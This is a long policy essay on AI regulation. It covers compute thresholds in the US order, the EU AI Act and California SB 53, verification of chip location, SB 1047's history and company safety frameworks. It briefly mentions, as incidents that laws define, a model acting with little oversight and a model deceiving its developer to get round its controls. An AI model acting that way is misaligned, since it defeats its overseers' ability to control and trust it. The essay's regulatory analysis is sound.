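In October 2023 President Biden's executive order on AI used the same number, though this does not prove that the drafters took it from the paper. Under the order's text in the Federal Register (2023), companies had to tell the government if they were training or planned to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. They also had to report how they protected the model, who held its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how it performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of computing clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second had to report each cluster's location and computing power. At its theoretical maximum, a cluster at that threshold would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations. The order also told the Commerce Department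 to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. The order rested on presidential authority and lasted only until January 2025.

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25. Heim and Koessler (2024) noted in *Training Compute Thresholds* that, as of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26, while several existing models had passed 10^25 or probably had. The American order was therefore aimed at future models, while the EU's law covered some already in use. The computing used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, so a tenfold difference amounts to about 20 months of growth.

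California returned to the higher threshold in SB 53, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI laws). According to METR's comparison of the laws, New York and Illinois adopted the same test.

### A first filter

Compute is indirect evidence of danger. Using more of it tends to reduce a model's errors in training, which tends to make the model more capable, and more capable models tend to carry more risk. Heim and Koessler, both then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, accept that each of these links is imperfect. They defend compute thresholds because better measures are harder to use. Nobody can evaluate a model before it is trained, and a developer can choose easy tests or train a model to do badly on them. A developer that cuts its training compute to escape a rule, however, usually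 gets a weaker model. A cloud company can also confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the customer's data or code.

They therefore want to use the threshold as a first filter. A company that crosses it should have to notify the government and evaluate the model, and the results should determine which safeguards it needs. Some precautions, such as stronger security, can begin at the threshold, as long as the company may drop them if the model proves harmless. US environmental regulators similarly check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before doing a full risk assessment.

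The compute threshold has more influence when a statute uses it alone to decide who has duties. Under SB 53, California cannot add a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations or exempt a harmless one trained with 1.1 × 10^26. Capability still matters above the threshold, because large developers must describe in their safety frameworks how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. But each company sets its own capability thresholds, with no statutory minimum, so Heim and Koessler's second stage has become largely the company's responsibility.

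The AI Act is closer to what they proposed. A model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is only presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and can argue that the model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its training data and number of users. The disadvantage is that a company with a smaller model cannot be sure whether the Commission will designate it.

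| Instrument | Compute threshold | Added financial test | Who could change coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (revoked 2025) | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | None | The Commerce Department |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | The European Commission, for single models or for the number itself |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for most duties | The legislature |

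The Commission may need to use its power to change the compute threshold. The AI Act is concerned with capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and Heim and Koessler infer that the threshold should move as those models improve. METR's comparison, updated in July 2026, still lists the threshold as 10^25. If training compute kept growing fourfold a year after 2024, the EU's threshold now covers models well behind the frontier.

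### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Engineers often estimate training compute as C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token: about two when the model makes a prediction and about four when the training program works out how to improve the model.

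C = 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

The model's training compute is 3.6 times the EU's threshold and 36 per cent of California's, so the model falls under the AI Act's presumption of systemic risk but not under SB 53. The developer would need to train the same model on about 42 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold.

The European Commission's guidelines (2025) describe one way to estimate compute from a model's architecture, as in this example, and another from the hardware, in which a developer multiplies the number of chips by their speed and running time. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Training the model in the example would therefore take about 19,000 of these chips ten weeks, and longer in practice, because chips rarely run at full speed during training. The Commission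 also sets a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for counting a model as general-purpose at all. The model must exceed that threshold and be able to generate content such as language.

The formula overestimates training compute if N includes parameters that the model does not use for every token. In a "mixture of experts" design, each token passes through only part of the model. If the 400-billion-parameter model used 40 billion parameters for each token, its training compute would be 3.6 × 10^24 operations, which is below both thresholds.

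The total also depends on which training counts. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the initial run, because later fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent and developers repeat it so often that measuring it each time would be a burden. EU and California legislators counted it anyway, a choice that looks better now that more of the gains come from later training. If the developer in the example spent another 6.5 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, SB 53 would apply.

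### What training compute misses

Training compute excludes the operations a model performs in use, so neither law counts them, even though models can often solve harder problems if they reason for longer or try many answers. The example model takes about 2N operations, or 8 × 10^11, to generate each token, so a million tokens of reasoning take about 8 × 10^17. Heim and Koessler cited estimates that enhancements after the initial training run could improve a model as much as training it with 5 to 20 times more compute would. The upper estimate exceeds the tenfold gap between the EU's threshold and California's. They thought a safety margin of about ten times could allow for future enhancements, and that a small model was unlikely to overtake one trained with far more compute.

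Distillation is harder to deal with. A developer can train a small "student" model on text written by a larger "teacher" model, and the student learns some of what the teacher can do without repeating the teacher's training. Training a student with 30 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens takes only 9 × 10^23 operations. Under the AI Act's guidance, compute used to generate synthetic data also counts. If the 400-billion-parameter model wrote all 5 trillion tokens, this would add about 4 × 10^24 operations, but the student would still be below the EU's threshold. SB 53 counts the compute used for later changes to an existing model, but a student trained from scratch is arguably a new one. Students usually perform worse than their teachers, so distillation is an imperfect way around the law, but it weakens Heim and Koessler's argument that a developer cannot reduce compute without losing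 capability.

Training methods also improve, so a fixed number of operations produces a more capable model each year. If the computing needed for a given capability halved every year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 1.25 × 10^25 in three years, and SB 53 would no longer apply to models that had it. A legislature could lower the threshold, but the law would then cover more start-ups and universities. Chips also get cheaper, which lets more developers reach any given threshold and is a reason to raise it. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a formula that would lower the threshold automatically as newer models did better on standard tests. Neither the EU nor California has adopted such a formula.

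There is another gap when a company publishes a model just below the threshold and somebody else trains it further. Anderljung and colleagues proposed light duties for anyone who openly releases a model within a factor of 10 or 100 of the threshold. SB 53 imposes no such duties, but its definition of a frontier model appears to count the original training compute along with any added later, so the second developer might have to comply.

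The limits of compute thresholds are clearest in biology. The 2023 executive order set a separate threshold for biological models because they typically need about 100 times less computing than general-purpose ones. Heim and Koessler doubted that compute thresholds suited specialised tools, such as those that predict protein shapes. Data quality matters more for these tools, and many laboratories can afford to train one.

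### Money and companies as the test

California's vetoed SB 1047 set thresholds for both training compute and its cost. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, one version applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, calculated at the market price of cloud computing. A cost threshold exempts cheap models, but it allows developers to use more compute as prices fall. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^26 operations cost $70 million, using a price assumption they called optimistic. At that price, the bill would have applied only to models trained with more than about 1.4 × 10^26 operations.

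A mid-2025 draft of SB 53 relied on compute alone, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted. The final statute puts most of its duties on developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Counting affiliates' revenue stops a company from splitting itself up to avoid the law. But revenue is poor evidence of danger. A start-up that raised billions from investors and trained a model above 10^26 operations would have no duty to publish a safety framework if it sold almost nothing.

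A test based on research spending would cover that start-up. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for regulating the company instead of the model, and suggested AI research and development spending as one possible test. Much of the risk comes from how a company behaves across all its models, including how it guards their weights and uses them internally. A company-based rule could also apply to a distilled model that no compute threshold would cover. But accountants have some freedom in what they count as research, and a large firm might spend heavily on AI without building anything near the frontier. Regulating the developer also does little about a model that other people have already downloaded and changed.

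Tests based on capability or on the number of users would be closer to the actual risk, but a developer cannot know the result of either before training. Heim and Koessler suggest adding them at a later stage. SB 53 leaves room for a different test, because from January 2027 California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and advise the legislature on updating them. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them and whether outsiders can verify it, and both considerations favour keeping a compute threshold.

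### Tracing the chips

A threshold does little about a developer who secretly obtains restricted chips in another country. The United States limits exports of its best AI chips to China, but smugglers evade the limits. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, told Transformer that smugglers usually use a shell company to import chips legally into a country such as Malaysia, then relabel them and ship them on. The Commerce Department's export-control office has too few staff to track many of these shipments.

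Two policy papers from 2024 proposed technical help. *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security, recommended building security functions into AI chips. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concentrated on finding out where a chip is. The best-known method measures how long the chip takes to answer a message:

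1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a message that nobody could predict.
2. The chip signs the message with a secret key that identifies it and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures the time for the round trip.
4. The server works out the greatest distance the signal could have covered in that time.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to go from a landmark server to a chip and back, it spent at most 5 milliseconds going each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. Slow equipment or an indirect route can only make a chip seem further away than it is. Measuring from several landmarks in different places narrows the area further.

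Suppose an exporter sold a chip for use in Kuala Lumpur, about 2,500 kilometres from Shenzhen, China. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from the chip in 10 milliseconds over fibre, the chip is not in Shenzhen, because a reply from there would take at least 25. A slow reply is much weaker evidence, since congestion might have caused it, so an inspector would have to look for the chip. The method also works poorly near borders, where a few kilometres make almost no difference to the delay. If somebody extracted the chip's secret key, another machine near the server could answer in its place.

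Even a perfect location check cannot show who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia and use them over the internet. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) describes a rule on this kind of remote access, which the Commerce Department issued in November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that will give companies from China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power, equal to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. This is also a compute threshold, but it measures the capacity available to a customer instead of the operations used to train a model. At full speed, 750 H100s would take about five months to perform 10^25 operations and more than four years to perform 10^26.

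### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster led a matching bill in the House, H.R. 3447. The original text, as summarised in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), would require the Commerce Department to mandate location verification on advanced chips before export. Companies would have to report tampering or diversion, and the department would study further security features. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan also called for exploring location verification.

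Supporters of the bill mostly talk about competition with China. FDD Action (2026), a group that lobbies on national security, quotes a former US official's estimate that the best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's and will be 17 times as powerful by 2027. The bill contains no test of whether a model is dangerous. It could still help with societal-scale risks, since any agreement to limit training, including the compute caps in some draft treaties, would depend on knowing where the chips are.

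The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objects that a mandatory location feature could give attackers a new way into the chips and the systems that run on them. The CAIS Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, replies that the bill requires no particular technology and would allow periodic on-site audits, which would suit chips with no internet connection. Audits avoid creating a new remote weakness, but they need inspectors and give smugglers time to move the chips between visits.

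The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). By November the Senate had added the measure to its version of the annual defence bill, along with measures on congressional oversight of chip exports and on chipmaking equipment. The House's version had no comparable provisions, so negotiators had to decide whether to keep them (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) attributed the growing support to the Democrats' election victory and a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive. The White House had taken part in discussions but had not endorsed the bills.

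In early December, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include all three measures. His was the last approval needed to put them in the final package, according to unnamed people in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. That made enactment likely, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but the negotiators had not yet released their text and both chambers still had to vote. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, had successfully lobbied to remove a different chip measure from the defence bill.

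Nvidia and other chip companies had earlier called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Days before Scott's decision, Nvidia announced that foreign companies renting out its chips would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report the chips' location for US government audits. The announcement weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, but the requirement covers established cloud companies, not the shell companies that smugglers use. According to Eastland, the Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department accept either location tracking or "inventory monitoring". If Congress passes the act, officials will still have to decide whether a vendor's software is enough or whether the chip itself must verify its own location.

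## California's SB 1047: a vetoed bill and the expert report that followed

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill to make developers of the largest AI models guard against catastrophic misuse and accidents. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), lists three advocacy groups as co-sponsors: the CAIS Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. In California, a sponsor is an outside organisation that proposes a bill or helps draft it, then lobbies for it. The legislator who introduces the bill is its author and negotiates the amendments.

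The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety sponsored SB 1047 and helped turn its concerns into statutory language, but it had no vote on the bill. Lawmakers rewrote the bill several times, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He then asked a group of academics for a report, which informed SB 53 the following year.

### What the final bill required

As sent to the governor, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have updated both operation counts every year, but it could not have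 changed the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation.

The developer's duties concerned "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it, as well as other comparably serious harms. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The bill did not define "mass casualties", whereas SB 53 later gave a number.

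Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control. A shutdown could do damage if, for example, a power company relied on the model, so the developer had to consider disruption to critical infrastructure. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol describing its tests, its safeguards and the conditions for a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed it. It had to publish a redacted copy and show the state attorney general the full one on request.

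Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm. The developer also had to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and could not go ahead if an "unreasonable risk" remained. This prohibition made SB 1047 more than a disclosure law, because a company would have broken the law by releasing a dangerous model even if it had described the model accurately.

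Under the bill, the developer would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, have a senior executive sign an annual statement of compliance, and report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. Reportable incidents included theft of a model's weights and a model acting in ways no user had requested, if the event increased the risk of critical harm. Cloud companies would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to shut down those customers' work.

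SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to stop employees from taking safety concerns to the attorney general or the labor commissioner, or to punish them for doing so. The protection extended to contractors and unpaid advisers. It also covered warnings about models too small to fall under the rest of the bill, even if the employer had broken no law.

The bill would have judged most of a developer's conduct by "reasonable care". A court would have considered the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. No single factor would have been decisive. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30 per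 cent for a later violation ($20 million and $60 million for a model with $200 million of training compute). The attorney general could also have sought damages and court orders.

### Where the provisions came from and how they changed

The Senate committee noted that the bill used the compute threshold from President Biden's executive order, a threshold Anderljung and colleagues had suggested earlier. The committee also noted that seven large AI companies had promised the White House in 2023 to test their models and protect the weights. SB 1047 would have made similar measures mandatory.

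The audit requirement has the clearest link to a research organisation's proposal. The March 2024 version of the bill only suggested third-party audits "as appropriate". The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had called for a pause in training the most powerful models, told the committee that technology companies should not be "grading their own homework" and recommended mandatory independent audits. The committee's staff quoted this advice and suggested that Wiener consider it. By June the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had proposed mandatory audits from 2028, and the final bill brought the date forward to 2026. The institute also wanted to delete the $500 million damage threshold, which it thought developers could hardly assess in preliminary tests, but the threshold stayed.

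In March the bill had centred on a "positive safety determination", a finding that a developer could reasonably exclude dangerous capabilities in its model. Before training, the developer had to consider whether it could make this finding and, if it did, certify it under penalty of perjury to a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division. Industry groups called this a catch-22, since nobody can test a model that does not exist. The Senate committee replied that a developer who could not make the finding could still train the model if it adopted safeguards. By June the bill no longer contained the finding, and every covered developer had to adopt the safeguards.

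The largest changes came in August. Nathan Calvin of the CAIS Action Fund listed them for the sponsors in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*:

- "Reasonable assurance" of safety became "reasonable care", the usual test in American injury law. A developer would answer for careless conduct, but could escape blame for a harm that care would not have prevented.
- The perjury penalty and the Frontier Model Division disappeared. The existing Government Operations Agency took over the division's main tasks under a nine-member Board of Frontier Models.
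- Developers faced civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat.
- The text no longer named full shutdown or deletion of a model among the remedies that a court could order, although developers still had to be capable of a shutdown.
- Companies had to publish redacted protocols and audit reports, and auditors faced binding rules and penalties for false reports.

In *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, Zeff (2024) attributed part of the change to advice from Anthropic, and Wiener said he had addressed the company's core concerns. According to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024), Anthropic then concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but still found parts of it "concerning or ambiguous".

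The August penalty rule made the bill's preventive duties hard to enforce. A developer that skipped its annual audit would have faced no fine unless harm or an imminent threat followed. The attorney general could have asked for an injunction, but Calvin acknowledged that California courts grant one only when there is a threat of irreparable injury. The publication duty would have partly made up for this, because journalists and customers could have seen that a protocol or audit report was missing.

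### The objections

Industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that the bill confused size with danger. They wrote that a small malicious model could be riskier than a large, well-behaved one, and that any compute threshold would be obsolete within a year. Wiener defended compute as a guide to capability and added that tests of existing models showed warning signs of what much larger ones might do. The annual update addressed obsolescence, at least in principle. The objection about small models was harder to meet because SB 1047 had no equivalent of the lower threshold that Biden's order set for biological models.

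The Senate committee described the March version's "kill switch" as covering all copies of a model on all computers. No developer of an open model could achieve this after publishing the weights for anyone to download. The June amendments limited the duty to copies the developer controlled. The trade publication Maginative reported that critics also feared developers would become liable for harmful changes others made to their models. Calvin replied that the August text held a developer responsible only if its model had caused or "materially enabled" the harm.

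That reply did not fully answer the objection. The Assembly committee's staff compared the compute threshold for fine-tuning with the amount of data that can change a model. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, by a leaked estimate, but about 200,000 could begin to alter a model's behaviour, according to the company's own guidance. The original developer would therefore have had to anticipate changes far smaller than those that shifted responsibility to someone else, which the staff doubted was possible. The final definition added another difficulty because, read literally, it counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, so cheaply altered copies fell outside both categories. This was probably a drafting mistake, but a court might have had to resolve it.

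Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, said that the bill made developers engage in "speculative fiction" about out-of-control machines. The Senate committee's staff pointed to the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk, and to support for the bill from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers. These endorsements show that serious scientists shared the concern, but they do not measure the risk. The Center's lobbying arm was sponsoring the bill, but the statement's signatories also included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which the bill was likely to regulate.

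Some opponents wanted California to wait until the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body, had finished its guidance. Wiener said that he would support a federal law but that Congress had been slow to regulate technology. He responded to fears about start-ups by pointing out that the bill's duties applied only above the $100 million and $10 million thresholds.

### The governor's reasons

The Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, an announcement from Senator Scott Wiener's office that day. The same office reported the final Senate vote as 29 to 9. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate, so the Assembly majority would have been too small for an override.

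Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, rejected two of the opponents' arguments. He wrote that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing. His main objection was that the bill regulated only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and so imposed strict standards on even the basic functions of a large system.

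Each of these criticisms would lead to a different law. A bill that covered small dangerous models would apply to some of the start-ups that opponents wanted to protect. A bill based on where AI is used would suit software that screens job applicants or controls a power grid, but it could miss a general chatbot that helped someone make a weapon at home. Newsom had a stronger case for asking for "empirical trajectory analysis", since Wiener accepted that existing models did not yet have the hazardous capabilities. But Newsom also cited federal work on safety guidance as a better-informed alternative, and less than four months later President Trump revoked the executive order that had directed much of it.

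Senator Scott Wiener replied that the companies' voluntary commitments were not enforceable and that the veto left the companies without binding restrictions, according to his office. Newsom had signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the previous month, but he described them as addressing specific, known risks.

### The California Report

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that experts would help the state develop safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). Three of them led the resulting working group: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Fortune (2024) pointed out that Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 and ran an AI start-up that had raised $230 million.

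Bommasani and 22 co-authors circulated a draft of the California Report in March 2025, invited comments and published the final version that June. Reviewers of the draft included Bengio, who had supported SB 1047, and Arvind Narayanan, who is sceptical of forecasts of catastrophe. The report explains that it could not rely on randomised trials, as medical policy often does, because the science of testing AI was immature. Its evidence included historical cases. It leaves out effects on jobs and the environmental impact of data centres.

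The report compares AI with the internet, where early technical and policy choices shaped how the network developed and became hard to reverse. This is a reason to assess AI's risks before its design settles. The report also concludes from the history of consumer products and energy that government should use industry's expertise but have a way to check its claims.

Under this "trust but verify" approach, outsiders check what companies disclose. Independent evaluators would need legal protection, or "safe harbors", for their research, and employees would need protection when they report problems. A system for reporting adverse events would collect evidence of harm after release, so that existing regulators could act on it or identify gaps in their powers.

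The table compares the eight principles in the California Report with the final text of SB 1047. "Left out" means the principles do not mention the measure, not that they reject it.

| Element of SB 1047 | Closest match in the eight principles | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Protection for whistleblowers | Clear protection for whistleblowers | Kept |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | Adverse event reporting, with no deadline | Softened |
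| Coverage by compute and training cost | Thresholds that suit the policy's aim, such as compute or number of users, and that the state can replace | Softened |
| Binding, published safety protocol | Disclosure of safety practices and testing | Softened |
| Annual independent audit | Third-party evaluation, with safe harbors | Softened |
| Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Early risk assessment and mitigation, with no legal standard of care | Softened |
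| Board of Frontier Models | Review of existing regulators' powers, with new authority where there are gaps | Softened |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | None | Left out |
| Full shutdown capability | None | Left out |
| Checks on cloud customers | None | Left out |
| Civil penalties | None | Left out |

Most of what remained is process regulation in Casper and colleagues' sense, without the measures that could have kept a model off the market. The principles only partly match the veto message. Newsom had criticised a threshold based on compute and cost, whereas Bommasani and colleagues called thresholds imperfect but often necessary and kept compute as an option. California adopted much of the disclosure approach in SB 53 in 2025, Illinois later required audits, and proposals for shutdown powers returned in 2026.

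### Sponsors, funders and people who change jobs

The same small community supplied much of the research behind SB 1047, the lobbying for it and the expert advice that followed. One criticism is that this gives unelected specialists too much influence. One donor could fund the study that identifies a risk, the institute that proposes a remedy and the group that sponsors the bill. An expert who hopes to work for an AI company or a large funder also has a reason not to offend it, even if nobody applies pressure.

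People move between these organisations. *Trust but Verify*, the November 2026 Carnegie study by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues on putting SB 53 into practice, lists 18 authors and advisers. By publication, Cuéllar had joined Anthropic, Dean Ball had joined OpenAI, and Michael Chen had moved to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. Stephen Clare and Alasdair Phillips-Robins were at Coefficient Giving, a foundation that funds AI safety research. The author notes disclose these moves, which are not evidence that anyone changed a conclusion to get a job.

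Cuéllar co-led the California Report in 2025, before he had an announced role at Anthropic. In January 2026, while still president of Carnegie, he joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission (Anthropic, 2026). He left Carnegie in July, and in August Anthropic made him its chief global affairs officer, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*. The later job is weak evidence of bias in the California Report. Holding both the Carnegie and Trust posts at once is a stronger reason for concern about the Carnegie study, because that study examined a law that regulates Anthropic.

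The usual reply is that few people understand how companies train and test frontier models, and most of them have worked for a developer, a safety institute or a funder. A government that excluded them all would depend even more on what companies chose to tell it. Opponents of SB 1047 raised a similar concern when they doubted that the Frontier Model Division would have enough expertise. The sponsors' role was also public, and other groups had influence too. Industry associations lobbied against the bill, Anthropic obtained amendments, and the governor vetoed it. A prominent opponent of the bill co-led the governor's expert group.

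When experts are scarce, it is reasonable to hire people with outside connections, but that does not excuse undisclosed interests or interests they keep while serving. SB 1047 partly addressed this problem in its rules for the Board of Frontier Models. The bill reserved one seat for a member of the AI industry and another for an AI safety expert, but barred every member from taking outside instructions or holding a financial interest in a company that the board regulated. It did not require former members to wait before joining such a company.

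## Company safety frameworks: from voluntary policy to statutory duty

By the time Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, several AI companies had voluntarily published safety policies much like the protocol the bill would have required. Researchers had proposed these safety frameworks a year earlier. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act made them mandatory for the largest developers, but let the companies decide most of the content.

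### If-then commitments

Most safety frameworks center on if-then commitments, which say that if a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky added that the developer should delay its work if the safeguards are not ready in time. People can agree on such a commitment while disagreeing about the risk. Someone who thinks no model will ever help build a weapon can accept it because they would expect it to require nothing beyond testing.

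Suppose a developer fears that its next model could help a novice grow a dangerous virus. As a harmless substitute, it has volunteers attempt a 20-step laboratory protocol, one group using a search engine and the other using the model. The developer promises that if the model group completes at least twice as many steps, it will not release the model until a filter blocks 99 per cent of dangerous requests. In the trial, the search-engine group completes 5 steps on average and the model group completes 12, so the promise takes effect. Testers then send the filter 1,000 disguised dangerous requests. It blocks only 97 per cent of them, so the developer has to improve it before releasing the model.

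Both numbers in the promise are judgements. If the developer had set the threshold at three times as many steps, the same trial would not have required it to do anything. The result also depends on how closely the harmless protocol resembles the dangerous one, and nobody can check that directly without taking the risk the test is meant to avoid.

### From METR's proposal to the Seoul commitments

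In September 2023 the evaluation group METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed that developers adopt "responsible scaling policies". Each developer would state which capabilities it could handle safely with its current protections, and when it would stop until those protections improved. Anthropic published the first such policy the same month, after consulting METR's staff.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens. Anthropic placed its models of the time at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with tools such as search engines, or showed early signs of acting autonomously. Level 3 called for stronger security and stricter controls on use. To avoid missing new capabilities between tests, Anthropic promised to test for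 the next level at least every three months, and whenever the effective computing used in training had grown fourfold. It also promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its safeguards. OpenAI published a comparable policy in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

Anthropic first applied its level 3 safeguards in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. This was roughly how METR had hoped such policies would work. But about a week earlier, Anthropic had made its level 3 security standard easier to meet by narrowing it so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders.

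At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Zhipu AI in China as well as the leading American developers. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments were soft law, so no government could penalise a signatory for publishing late or setting a threshold too high, but they spread METR's idea well beyond the companies that had first adopted it.

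### SB 53, duty by duty

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. In its findings, the legislature cited the California Report and observed that some companies' voluntary reporting was too inconsistent to protect the public. Some of the law's duties apply to every frontier developer, but most apply only to "large" developers above the revenue threshold.

A large developer must publish a safety framework, which the statute calls a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it sets and tests capability thresholds, which safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The company must also describe how it reviews its tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively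 in-house. Because the company only has to describe its approach, one that rarely uses outside assessors could comply on that point by saying so. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

The developer must also follow its framework. This is the largest change from the voluntary system, because a company that fails to keep its promises now breaks a statute. Unlike the FTC in a deception case, the Attorney General does not have to show that the failure misled a consumer.

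Whenever a frontier developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report covering basic facts such as the model's intended uses. In its report, a large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and the role outsiders played in them. It may redact trade secrets and sensitive security information, but it must keep the full text for five years. Every three months, it must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, unless it sets another "reasonable schedule" by writing to the office. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

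Frontier developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services. The statute recognises four kinds:

- somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

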